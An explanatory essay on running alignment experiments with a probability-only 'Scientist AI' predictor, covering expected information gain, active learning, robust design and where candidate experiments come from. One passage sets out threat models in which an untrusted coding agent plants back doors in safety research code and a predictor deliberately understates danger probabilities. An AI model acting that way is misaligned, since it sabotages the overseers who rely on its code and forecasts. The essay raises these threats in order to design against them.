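# Designing and Running Alignment Experiments When the AI Only Predicts

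## What is left to do when the AI only predicts

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it consists of experiments in which researchers train models in different ways, alter the internals of trained models, and measure how the behaviour changes. AI systems can now do part of this work themselves. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), the British research funding agency ARIA describes "AI Scientists", systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories, process the results and begin again. Such a system is an agent, meaning that it takes actions to reach a goal.

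Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has argued since 2025 for a different tool with a similar name, a "Scientist AI" that would only answer questions with probabilities. If researchers use such an AI to study alignment, someone or something else has to do the rest of the work, and how much is left depends on exactly what the AI returns.

### A question in, a probability out

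A predictor is an AI that receives a question and its context, returns a probability, and takes no actions. *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example from LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the idea. The input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05.

An ordinary language model computes the probability that a particular word comes next in a text, while a predictor computes the probability that a statement is true. The two probabilities can differ greatly, because a popular falsehood is very likely to appear in text.

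Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the output as Q(y | x), where x is the context, y is a statement that is either true or false, and Q is a number between 0 and 1. They also require the predictor to be stateless, meaning that its output depends only on the current question. A researcher can submit the statement "switching off this component will stop the model from flattering users" and get a number back, but someone still has to write the statement and, afterwards, switch off the component.

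### The parts of Scientist AI

Scientist AI is the most fully specified design for a predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. A world model generates theories, which are candidate cause-and-effect explanations of the data, each in proportion to its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. An inference machine then answers questions by combining the theories' implications, weighted by those probabilities.

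The 2026 paper divides the labour differently, separating prediction from action more sharply. The predictor assigns probabilities. A separately trained model, the "Explainer", proposes statements that might help to explain a question, and the predictor estimates the probability of each. The scaffold around both models is ordinary, inspectable code that submits the questions, calls tools and controls which answers are released. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, assigns searching and tool use to this separate code. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the scaffold withholds the answer.

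The predictor can answer a question in two ways, directly or by averaging over the statements that the Explainer proposes. The two answers ought to agree, because probabilities obey the law of total probability:

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

The probability of X should equal the sum, over every possible explanation z, of the probability of z times the probability of X if z holds. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that when a model fails this test, its answer depends on how the questioner broke the question down. Two researchers who divided the same problem into different theories could get different forecasts for the same experiment. LawZero's training objective penalises such inconsistencies, but today's commercial language models have not been trained this way.

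Before training, a process called contextualization labels every record as a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs count as facts. Nearly everything else enters the training data as a report that somebody made a claim, with the source and date attached, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The sentence "our method reduces deception" in a published paper would therefore be labeled a claim, while the logged output of the paper's test script could be labeled a fact.

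Scientist AI is still a design. The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it and leaves empirical validation to future work. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating "core components" of the system. In September the Canadian and German governments committed C$300 million, which according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* will pay for more researchers and computing infrastructure. In November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under construction. Late that month LawZero's list of its own work, *Research*, contained the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview and a study of whether language models can detect tampering with their internal activity, but no trained Scientist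 AI. Evidence on how well AI forecasts experiments must therefore come from other models, mostly language models that researchers have asked for probabilities.

### Two experiments and the cycle around them

Two kinds of experiment that alignment researchers routinely run illustrate the division of work. Researchers can use both to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

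The first is an intervention on a trained network. For example, researchers may want to know which part of a model causes it to agree with users' mistaken claims. They switch off one component, or replace its signals with signals recorded on a different input, and repeat the same test questions. If the model stops agreeing with the mistakes, the component was part of the cause. Each test needs only a few passes through the network, so it usually takes little compute.

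The second is a comparison of training recipes. Researchers train two copies of the same model. One learns only from examples of good answers, while the other also gets a reward whenever human raters approve of its answer. The researchers then give both copies the same test and compare how often each endorses a false claim. This requires two training runs, which can take weeks of computing for a large model.

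In both cases the work follows a cycle, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2025 as going from data to theories, then to an experiment that could distinguish between them, then to new data. This cycle can be divided more finely into six steps.

| Step | What probabilities can supply | What someone or something else must do |
|---|---|---|
| Form theories | The probability of each theory | Write the theories down |
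| Propose runs | A check on whether a proposed run is dangerous | Write down runs that are possible and worth considering |
| Choose one | The likely outcomes of each run under each theory | Turn these into a score, set the budget, decide |
| Carry it out | A forecast to compare with the result | Write the code, launch it, repair it when it fails |
| Record the result | The probability that a surprising result is a mere bug | Save the output and label it as a measurement or a claim |
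| Update | New probabilities for the theories | Put the result into the next question, or into the data for the next round of training |

A "run" here is an experiment that is carried out, and a "forecast" is a prediction of an experiment's outcome made without completing it. The score in the third step might be the expected information gain, which is how much a run is expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories.

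Here is an example, with invented numbers, of the arithmetic that the right-hand column leaves to be done. Suppose researchers have two theories about the sycophantic model. One is that a single component produces the agreement, and the other is that the behaviour is spread thinly over the whole network. The predictor gives the first theory a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. It also predicts that switching off the component would cut the rate of agreement by more than half with probability 0.9 if the first theory is true and 0.2 if the second is. The overall probability of a cut that large is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.69.

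The researchers then do the run. If the rate falls by more than half, the probability of the first theory rises to 0.63/0.69, or about 0.91. If not, it drops to 0.07/0.31, or about 0.23. A few lines of code can do these calculations once the predictor has supplied the four probabilities.

The calculation divides all the probability between the two theories that someone wrote down, even if both are wrong. If the component actually carries information about the user's tone and affects agreement only indirectly, the calculation will still push one of the two theories towards certainty. In Scientist AI, the Explainer is supposed to add more theories, and the formal theory gives every possible causal model a probability above zero. In practice, the averaging covers only the small set of statements that the Explainer proposes.

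The fourth step is to carry out the chosen experiment, which a model that only outputs probabilities cannot do. In the cycle that Bengio and colleagues sketched in 2025, humans "perform or simulate" the experiment. Whoever or whatever does this is called the executor, which could also be a fixed pipeline, a narrow tool or a coding model.

### Uncertainty about a computation

The word "simulate" deserves more attention in experiments on AI systems than it would in chemistry. In the intervention experiment, the researchers have the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the code and the test questions, which together determine the result. Nobody knows the result yet because nobody has done the computation, and running the experiment means doing it. A chemist who mixes two new compounds can't predict the outcome because relevant facts about the compounds are missing and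 can't be calculated from the existing notes.

Computational uncertainty is uncertainty about a result that known inputs already determine but that nobody has computed. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call a statement deducible from some evidence if its probability given that evidence is exactly 0 or 1, and they note that finding out which can take a great deal of computation. With unlimited computing power, the ideal answer to "will this script print a number above 50?" is always 0 or 1. A real predictor that returns 0.7 lacks the computation needed to settle the question.

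A good enough forecast could in principle replace a run of this kind with no loss, which no one can promise for chemistry. But it is awkward for the theory that an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from the intervention experiment. The outcome already follows from what is known, so the ideal probabilities give the run no value. It is valuable only to a reasoner with limited computing power. The 2026 paper leaves to future work the question of how much of a predictor's uncertainty is computational. Until someone can measure that, a researcher who gets 0.7 back cannot tell whether more computation would settle the matter or whether the facts are missing.

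Some of the predictor's uncertainty comes from missing information rather than limited computation. The 2026 design limits the length of a question, and a large network has billions of weights, so the question will normally describe the network instead of including it. As a result, the predictor lacks some information about the weights. Training adds more uncertainty. Researchers can fix the seed for a training job's random choices in advance, but parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences can grow over a long job.

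The largest remaining task is to justify the general conclusions researchers want to draw. Even a perfect forecast of the sycophancy rates from two training jobs would not establish that rewarding approval makes models sycophantic, because that claim also covers models nobody has trained yet, on data nobody has collected.

### Why separate the predicting from the acting

Letting one capable agent do all six steps would be simpler, but the proponents reject this for a reason specific to safety research. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues considered the risk of using an untrusted agent to help design a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans. The agent might propose code with back doors, which are hidden ways for it to later make the system do something its builders did not intend, and the builders might be unable to find them. The danger is greater here than in most other fields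 because the research produces the next AI system or the method for controlling it.

A predictor has much less room to hide a back door, because it only returns a number between 0 and 1 for a statement that somebody else wrote. It could still do a lot of damage by returning 0.02 where 0.4 was right on exactly the questions about whether a design is dangerous. Its proponents try to prevent this through training, above all through consequence-invariance, the rule that no training signal may depend on what the predictor's outputs bring about in the world. This argument covers only the predictor. The run still needs code, and if an untrusted coding model writes it, the back-door problem returns at the fourth step.

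Sceptics worry that research needs someone who acts. Someone has to start the experiments, and researchers learn a good deal from running them, such as when a job crashes for an interesting reason or an odd curve makes somebody look at the raw outputs. If doing this well takes broad intelligence and a persistent aim, then the predictor will need a separate agent alongside it, even though the design removed agency from the predictor itself.

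In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into the scaffold. They concede that the scaffold may consult an untrusted agentic model, so the system as a whole may be an agent even though the predictor is not. Their safety theorem does not extend to agentic scaffolds. They claim that this arrangement puts the agency in code that people can read and audit, with a guardrail over it.

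How much this helps seems to depend on how much judgement the acting takes. Switching off a component and repeating a fixed list of questions is close to a routine, and a short script that a person has read can do it. The recipe comparison takes more judgement, because training jobs fail halfway, a mistake in preparing the data can look exactly like an effect of the recipe, and someone has to decide whether to trust the result or start again. A capable coding agent would save the most labour in this second experiment, but a back door would also be hardest to notice there.

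## Scoring an experiment by the information it should yield

A group studying why a model refuses requests might think of forty interventions and have time to test five. A predictor can give the probability of each possible outcome for all forty, but those probabilities alone don't rank the interventions. The standard way to rank them is by expected information gain, which is how much a run would reduce uncertainty about the theories, averaged over its possible outcomes.

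### From probabilities to a score

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty to experiments that people run to gain knowledge rather than to inform a decision.

Shannon called his measure entropy. If the possible results of something have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

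A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90% chance of happening has about 0.47 bits, and a result known in advance has 0.

Let t stand for a theory, x for a run and y for its outcome. Before the run, the uncertainty about the theories is the entropy of their probabilities, H(t). Afterwards it is the entropy of the posterior, which depends on how the run came out. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the formula averages over all the outcomes, weighting each by its probability:

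$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(t) - \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, H(t \mid y, x)$$

In this form the calculation needs a fresh posterior for every possible outcome. Bayes' rule gives an easier version. The factor by which an outcome raises the probability of a theory, P(t | y, x)/P(t), is always equal to the factor by which the theory raises the probability of the outcome, P(y | t, x)/P(y | x). Expected information gain is the average logarithm of this factor, so one can calculate it from the outcomes instead:

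$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_t P(t)\, H(y \mid t, x)$$

Here H(y | x) is the current uncertainty about the outcome, and the sum is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew the true theory. The formula subtracts the sum because it is noise that doesn't help distinguish the theories. The score is high when each theory makes a confident forecast and the forecasts differ.

A predictor can supply all the probabilities needed to compute this formula. Researchers ask it for the probability of each theory, then for the probability of each outcome with each theory in turn written into the context as a supposition. Ordinary code can then use the law of total probability to compute the overall probability of each outcome, P(y | x), and from there the entropies. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold gather information under explicit, audited criteria, and an auditor could check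 the arithmetic for this criterion by hand.

### Two runs with equally uncertain outcomes

Suppose a model refuses some requests and researchers have two theories about why. The first is that refusal depends on a single direction in the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A direction is a pattern in those numbers, and researchers can remove it. The second theory is that many directions contribute. The predictor gives each theory a 50% probability. The figures in this example are invented.

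In run A, researchers remove the direction and see whether refusals drop sharply. In run B, they retrain the model from another random seed and see whether the new model refuses more often than the old one.

| | Run A: remove the direction | Run B: retrain from another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the outcome if one direction is responsible | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the outcome if many are | 0.2 | 0.5 |
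| Overall probability | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 0.993 bits | 0.993 bits |
| Average entropy once the theory is known | 0.595 bits | 0.985 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0.397 bits | 0.007 bits |

The two outcomes are equally hard to predict, so choosing the run with the most uncertain outcome would not favor either one. But run A should yield more than fifty times as much information about the one-direction theory. If refusals collapse in run A, the theory's probability rises from 50% to 82%, and if they do not, it falls to 11%. Run B can only move it to 55% or 44%. Nearly all the uncertainty about run B comes from chance differences between training runs, which knowing how refusal works would not remove.

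*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to a simpler setting, the game 20 Questions, with a language model supplying the probabilities. On each turn, the method collects candidate answers, such as famous people, has the model estimate how each person would answer each possible question, and picks the question with the highest expected information gain. "Is this person European?" scores well because the answer splits the candidates and is clear for each one. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" scores close to zero because the answer would stay uncertain even if the player knew who the person was. Across several models, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask good questions. This is encouraging, but models predict facts about famous people much better than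 they predict what will happen to a network when a researcher deletes part of it.

Choudhury and colleagues also showed that incoherent probabilities can produce a negative score, which is impossible for an expected amount of information. Suppose researchers ask the predictor directly for the overall probability of run B's outcome and it returns 0.65, when the two theories imply 0.55. The entropy of the outcome is then 0.934 bits, and subtracting 0.985 bits, the expected entropy given the theory, leaves a negative number. Choudhury and colleagues therefore start from the probabilities of the hypotheses and of the answers given each hypothesis, and derive the rest. A scaffold that did the same would never produce a negative score.

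An overconfident predictor can still inflate the score, making an experiment look more informative than it is. If the correct probabilities for run A were 0.7 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the overall probability would still be 0.55, but the run would be worth only 0.067 bits, about a sixth of the original score.

### Counting the cost

The score so far does not include the compute a run uses. Suppose that run A takes one GPU-hour, or one hour on one AI chip. In a third possible run, C, researchers train a fresh copy of the model while suppressing the direction throughout. The copy fails to learn refusal with probability 0.95 if one direction is responsible and 0.05 if many are. Run C should yield 0.71 bits, compared with 0.40 for run A. But if run C takes 400 GPU-hours, it yields about 0.002 bits per GPU-hour, far less than run A's 0.40.

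Dividing by running time can mislead too. Run A gives its information only once, because a repeat would give the same result. If refusals do collapse, run C is still worth 0.46 bits that repeating run A cannot provide. The ratio also favors trivial checks. A check that takes one second and yields a thousandth of a bit scores 3.6 bits per hour, although there is only one bit to learn in total. When the total running time is fixed, it is safer to compare sets of runs that fit within it and pick the set that jointly yields the most information.

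*Bayesian Adaptive Calibration and Optimal Design* (2024) notes that designers of experiments have long included cost in their criteria. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separately tracks the resources used to carry out experiments, search for new theories and fit theories to data. Separate tracking would make sense for interpretability work, where thinking of an explanation can take more work than the intervention that tests it. None of these rankings determines whether the highest-ranked run is worth doing.

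### Information about the question that matters

The theories in the formula can be replaced by almost anything unknown. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, lists the best setting of a machine, the output of an algorithm and future predictions as examples. The choice of unknown has large effects. The clearest evidence comes from active learning, in which a model's own uncertainty determines which data to collect next. The model scores a pool of unlabelled examples, people label the one with the highest score, the model learns from the label, and the cycle repeats.

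A common score in this field is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is Lindley's measure applied to the model's parameters instead of to theories. In practice, researchers often sample several plausible versions of the model and look for examples on which each version is confident but the versions disagree.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) that much of what BALD collects is useless. In their extreme example, a model has to learn a smooth but otherwise unknown curve, and the user only cares about the stretch between 0 and 1. Measurements at widely spaced points far from that stretch each reveal something new about the curve, so the BALD score goes to infinity as their number and spacing grow, while what they reveal about the stretch goes to zero. The same problem appeared in their tests on simulated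 data. As they enlarged the pool of examples, it contained more obscure ones, which BALD chose, and the model's accuracy got worse.

Interpretability researchers should find this familiar, because there are countless useless facts to learn about a network with billions of weights.

The alternative that Bickford Smith and colleagues propose is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It measures how much the label of a candidate example tells the researchers about the answer to a random question of the kind they care about. If x* is such a question and y* its answer,

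$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H(y_* \mid x_*) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)\Big]$$

According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), the physicist David MacKay introduced the same quantity in 1992 under the name "Mean Marginal Information Gain".

The difference matters a great deal when the question is whether a model is safe. Suppose researchers want to know if a model will help with more than one in a thousand dangerous requests after release. The predictor assigns this a 30% probability, whichever theory of refusal is true and however run A comes out. So run A should yield no information about safety, though it should yield 0.40 bits about the mechanism. In another run, D, the researchers send the model several hundred dangerous requests in disguised wording. Run D raises an alarm with probability 0.8 if the model is unsafe in this sense and 0.1 if it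 is not, so it should yield 0.35 bits about safety. It may reveal nothing about how many directions are involved.

Run A could still matter for safety, for example if the one-direction theory implied that an attacker could easily switch refusals off. A prediction-oriented score would count that only if the target questions included attackers with access to the weights. The score therefore depends heavily on which targets the researchers choose. EPIG averages over the targets, so if they come from ordinary use, where perhaps one request in ten thousand is dangerous, a run that yields one bit about the dangerous requests adds only 0.0001 bits to the score. Researchers would do better to draw the targets from the situations they fear. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that EPIG doesn't require labels for the targets. This helps in safety research because nobody should test the model in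 some of the situations that matter most.

Another problem remains whatever targets are chosen, because entropy measures uncertainty and ignores how bad the possible outcomes are. If the predictor puts the chance of a disaster at 2%, only 0.14 bits of uncertainty remain, so every further test of that question scores less than run A, even though most people would want more tests. Lindley's measure was meant for gaining knowledge, but deciding whether to release a model requires weighing the harm of being wrong. Rainforth and colleagues describe a more general framework that can replace information with any measure of usefulness. A safety team could use it to weight a missed danger more heavily than a false alarm.

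Computing EPIG requires no retraining. *When, Where, How* (2026) calculates it from a tabular foundation model, a network that fills in missing table entries after seeing other rows, while the network's weights stay frozen. The method first queries the network for the probability of each possible label of a candidate row. It then adds the row to the context with each label in turn and queries the prediction on the target row again. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change that prediction. A predictor that takes no actions could answer all of these queries. A run with two outcomes and a yes-or-no target question would take three queries per target.

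### Computing the score when there are many outcomes

With five theories and a yes-or-no outcome, computing the score takes about ten questions to the predictor and some arithmetic. This gets harder when there are too many theories and outcomes to list. The outcome of a training run, for example, could be a whole curve or thousands of written answers.

The usual method is then nested sampling, or "nested Monte Carlo". A computer draws a theory at random and simulates an outcome that the theory could produce. To find out how surprising the outcome was overall, it draws a second set of theories and averages the probabilities they give to the same outcome. Repeating this for N simulated outcomes, with M theories in each inner average, gives the estimate

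$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log_2 \frac{P(y_n \mid t_n, x)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y_n \mid t'_m, x)}$$

This estimate is biased upward because the inner average is noisy, and the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average. More inner samples reduce the bias but increase the number of evaluations, which is N times M. Rainforth and colleagues recommend making M proportional to the square root of N. With 1,000 simulated outcomes and 32 inner theories, scoring a single candidate run would take 32,000 evaluations, each a separate question to the predictor. Even with the best balance of N and M, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for ordinary sampling.

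Several methods reduce the computation needed. One combines estimates made with different numbers of inner samples so that their biases cancel exactly, which restores the ordinary rate of convergence. Others train a small model to approximate the overall probability of each outcome, so it doesn't have to be estimated again for every sample. The computation for training and sampling then adds up instead of multiplying. This approximation gives a score that is too high on average, while a model trained to guess the theory from the outcome gives one that is too low, so researchers can use both to bracket the true value.

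Most of this literature also assumes a model that can simulate outcomes, which a predictor cannot do. Another model can generate the outcomes, or the researchers can divide them into ranges, such as "refusals fall by less than a tenth" and "refusals fall by more than half", and list every range. Coarser ranges can only lower the score, so any error they introduce is an underestimate. For a handful of written theories, I expect listing to be enough, without any sampling.

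The highest of many noisy estimates is often one that happened to be too high, so choosing it introduces an error. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) measured this error on a simulated regression problem. Picking the design with the highest estimate fell short of the best achievable score by 0.282 on average, even with 256 outer samples. Drawing designs at random, with better-scoring designs more likely, fell short by 0.018.

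### Looking more than one run ahead

Scoring runs one at a time can also go wrong when the estimates are perfect. Suppose a program labels the model's answers as refusals or not, and there is a 50% chance that somebody has swapped the two labels. Running an intervention and reading the program's labels then gives no information about the theories, because an apparent collapse in refusals could equally be a rise. Checking the program against a few hand-labelled answers gives none either, but doing both could settle which theory is right. Scored one step at a time, each gets zero, so run B ranks above both with its 0.007 bits.

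Adding the state of the labelling program to the list of unknowns would give the check a high score, but adding any other detail of the equipment would likewise give a high score to checking that detail. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026) counts only information about the quantities of interest, while still tracking the other unknowns. The remaining remedy is to plan ahead. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about one-step scores and trains a language model to choose informative sequences of experiments.

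The natural target for planning is the total information from the sequence of runs, which equals the sum of the gains expected at each step. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) takes this approach. It is difficult because the number of possibilities grows quickly with each step. With ten candidate runs and two outcomes each, planning one step ahead requires computing 10 scores, and planning three steps ahead requires 4,210.

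Rainforth and colleagues describe a way around this called deep adaptive design. Before the experiment begins, researchers simulate many sequences of runs and train a network, called a policy, to choose each run from the results so far. The policy then chooses almost instantly, and in the tests the paper reviews, it usually made better choices than one-step scoring. Speed is a big part of its appeal, because updating the theories and scores after every result is often too slow for real-time use, as *Step-DAD* (2025) notes. Alignment researchers need that speed less, since a training run can take weeks, which leaves plenty of time for these calculations. The policy is also a second trained model, rewarded for the information its choices produce. Training the predictor this way would break consequence-invariance. When planning only two or three steps with a short list of runs, researchers can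 avoid the problem by using ordinary code to search the possibilities.

### When the true theory is not on the list

The most serious failure occurs when the list of theories omits the true explanation. Suppose the model in the refusal example actually refuses because the researchers' requests look like test questions, which neither theory covers. In a possible run E, researchers rewrite the requests to read like ordinary messages. Under both theories, there is a 5% chance that refusals will collapse, so the expected information gain is exactly zero and run E ranks last, even though it is the only run that would expose the mistake.

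If the third theory is added with a probability of 10%, and refusals collapse in run E with probability 0.9 under that theory, the score of run E rises from zero to 0.27 bits even though the experiment itself hasn't changed.

Ma and colleagues prove that collecting more data need not help. In their example, one experiment measures an unknown quantity with some noise, and another measures something that current theories wrongly predict is always zero. Each repeat of the first experiment narrows down the unknown quantity, so its expected gain is always above zero. Under those theories, the second experiment's expected gain is exactly zero. A one-step rule therefore repeats the first experiment forever, so confidence keeps growing but the error is never found.

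Rainforth and colleagues describe a similar case. If researchers assume that an effect grows in proportion to a dose, the most informative doses are always the smallest and the largest. In alignment work, the dose might be how strongly researchers amplify a direction in the activations. Under the same assumption, they would test only the two extremes and miss an effect that peaks in the middle. The data would also be poorly suited to testing a different theory later.

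Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, explain that a wrong model does more damage here than in ordinary statistics because it distorts both the choice of data and their interpretation. They split the squared error of the fitted model into the error of the best model on the list, the distance between that model and the fitted one, and a term for how the two errors interact. The interaction can increase the total error or partly cancel it, depending on which data the researchers collect. Their remedy adds two terms to the score, one for data that resemble the cases of interest and one for data whose effect on the fit is likely to offset the model's bias. They report better results than from informativeness alone. The method needs a sample of the cases of interest, which safety researchers may not have.

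Other remedies make the score more cautious. Abdulsamad and colleagues imagine an opponent who can change the true process, within a fixed distance of the researchers' model, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The resulting score depends on a number between 0 and 1 for how much the researchers trust the model, where 1 gives Lindley's measure and values near 0 make every run look worthless. In a simulated comparison of two groups, where results varied more than the model assumed, the typical error fell from 0.106 at full trust to 0.071 at a setting of 0.147. But at that setting the chosen design put all 100 subjects in one group. On a regression problem, the error fell only from 0.257 to about 0.247. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead changes the rule for updating beliefs, and reports results about as good as the standard method's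 when the model is right and usually better when it is wrong.

These methods suit a theory that is roughly right but wrong about the noise. They seem less suited to the refusal example, where both theories are wrong and treating them cautiously does not supply the true explanation.

Ma and colleagues address the missing explanation. Their system proposes a change to the current theory and an experiment that would show whether the change is necessary. It scores the pair by how badly the current theory, even with its best-fitting parameters, would explain the results that the changed theory predicts. The system changes the theory only after the evidence passes a threshold. Before each result, it records the probability that a rival forecast gives to every possible outcome. As results arrive, it multiplies together the probabilities given to the outcomes that occurred, then divides the product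 by the highest probability the current theory can give the same results. At the first stage, it rejects the current theory when this ratio reaches 40.

The evaluation used 400 simulated physical systems with a budget of 32 experiments. The paired method, which chose the changes and the experiments together, recovered the exact mechanism in 89.5% of cases, against 79.5% for a version that applied the same test but chose them separately. Choosing experiments on which the candidate theories disagreed most recovered it in 57.75% of cases. Starting with a much larger list of mechanisms reached 77%, but required more than 400 fits per system, compared with 46 for the paired method.

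The system still builds its changes from a fixed set of parts. When the researchers removed the true mechanism from that set, the system reported that its parts were insufficient in 88% of cases and wrongly endorsed a theory in 5.5%. It could not invent the missing mechanism. The tests also covered only simulated systems that researchers could probe repeatedly. Experiments on such systems are more like interventions on a network than training runs that take weeks.

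Asking a language model for a longer list of hypotheses has limited benefit. Choudhury and colleagues found that models put far too much confidence in a few hypotheses and kept proposing ones that earlier answers had ruled out. They got better lists by asking for varied batches, discarding hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and giving the rest equal probability.

As a quick additional check, researchers can ask a predictor for the probability that refusals will collapse in run E, without mentioning any theory. If it returns 0.3 when both theories imply 0.05, then either the predictor is inconsistent or its forecast reflects an explanation that nobody has written down, and run E deserves a closer look despite its score of zero. The check fails if the predictor misses the same explanation the researchers do. To guard against this, Ma and colleagues give a fixed weight of 0.10 in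 their selection rule to covering the whole range of possible experiments. A research group could reserve a tenth of its runs for experiments that are uninformative according to its theories, and apply the same threshold to the results. If refusals collapse in one such run when both theories gave that a 5% chance, the likelihood ratio favoring a rival forecast of 50% rises by a factor of ten. A second surprise of the same size, in an independent run, brings the ratio to 100, well past the threshold of 40.

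## Where candidate experiments come from

Expected information gain can only rank runs that someone has already listed, and there are far too many possible runs to list them all. For example, a language model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads (small units that move information between words) in each layer allows 1,024 runs that switch off one head, 523,776 that switch off two, and about 178 million that switch off three. Researchers could also amplify a head instead of switching it off, and test each change on any set of prompts.

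The candidates for scoring can come from people, from a program that searches a template, or from a model trained to generate them.

### People propose and the predictor scores

In the simplest arrangement, researchers list the runs they think are worth doing, and the scaffold scores them using the predictor's probabilities. Nobody has to train another model. The researchers know which runs their equipment can handle, and they can explain to colleagues why they chose each one.

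Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested the scoring half of this arrangement in biology. They collected 96,000 hypotheses, such as "this drug lowers the activity of this gene in this type of cancer cell", and paired each with up to 16 related results from published data. They then trained an open language model to state the probability that a hypothesis was true, and called the trained model Ibis0.

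The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Half the hypotheses were true, so always answering 50% scores 0.25. Two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones, but their scores were not significantly better than 0.25. The best version of Ibis0 scored 0.177. When the researchers used Ibis0's probabilities to calculate the expected information gain of each possible next experiment, they got about 2.5 times as much information per experiment as they did by prompting the best commercial model.

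This is close to a predictor with a scaffold around it, and it suggests the arrangement can work. But the skill transferred poorly between fields. When the team trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 26% and 70% of its performance, depending on the area. Its probabilities still matched reasonably well how often the hypotheses were true, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. A predictor would probably need to learn from many alignment experiments before it could score new ones this well.

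Better scoring can't add a run that nobody thought of, such as the one that would reveal a missing theory.

### The scaffold searches a template

A template is an experiment with blanks in it, such as "remove component __ from layer __ and count refusals on dataset __". Templates for training experiments might leave the learning rate or the mix of data blank. Ordinary code fills in the blanks and scores the resulting runs. If there are few combinations, the code can try them all. Otherwise, it can use hill climbing, which starts from a random combination, changes one blank at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score.

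*ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) used hill climbing to work out what simulated learning agents compute internally, based on their choices. These agents are simple programs that repeatedly choose between options and sometimes receive a reward. Each experiment was a table showing which options would give a reward on each trial.

ATLAS starts with two random experiments, each defined by a table. After each result, it trains a new set of small neural networks on all the data so far and treats several of them as competing theories. It then searches for a table on which these networks would make different choices, flipping one entry at a time. To measure the disagreement, it simulates each network's choices and compares the probability that network assigns to them with the probability the others assign. This approximates the expected information gain. ATLAS repeats the search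 from 128 random starting tables and runs the best table it finds as the next experiment.

The researchers tested ATLAS on two kinds of learning program. After 100 experiments, it had recovered the correct internal structure of both in all eight attempts. Random tables took 1,000 experiments to do the same. A standard design from neuroscience, in which the chance of reward drifts over time, needed 1,000 experiments for the first program and never succeeded consistently with the second.

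Researchers would be unlikely to propose some of the designs. In a separate check, the search looked for a design that would distinguish two programs that differed only in how fast they learned. It produced long blocks of rewards interrupted by a single missing reward, and that gap appeared in all ten repeats of the search.

The search in this check took up to 5,000 steps from each of the 128 starts, so it may have scored as many as 640,000 designs. This was practical for ATLAS because its theories are small networks that code can simulate with little compute. If each score required ten questions to a large predictor, choosing one experiment could take 6.4 million questions. The test was also favorable because the networks could represent the programs they were meant to identify. Éltető and colleagues cite earlier work in which random experiments beat those chosen by theory, because a wrong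 theory led researchers to sample too narrowly.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) combines template search with a language model that writes theories. The language model is used only to suggest new theories when the current ones predict badly. Ordinary code weighs the theories and chooses the experiments. In a chemistry test, the code searched over seven continuous settings, such as temperature and acidity. In tests on blood glucose and simulated neurons, it tried every option on a short list.

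Template search is relatively easy to supervise because a person can read the template and remove dangerous options before the search begins. But the search can only find experiments that fit the template. For example, a template that varies only the layer and component can't produce an experiment that rewrites the requests to look less like a test.

### Training a model to generate experiments

Bengio and colleagues proposed the third approach in 2025. Because nobody can list every experiment worth scoring, they would train a separate model to generate experiments, using a generative flow network (GFlowNet).

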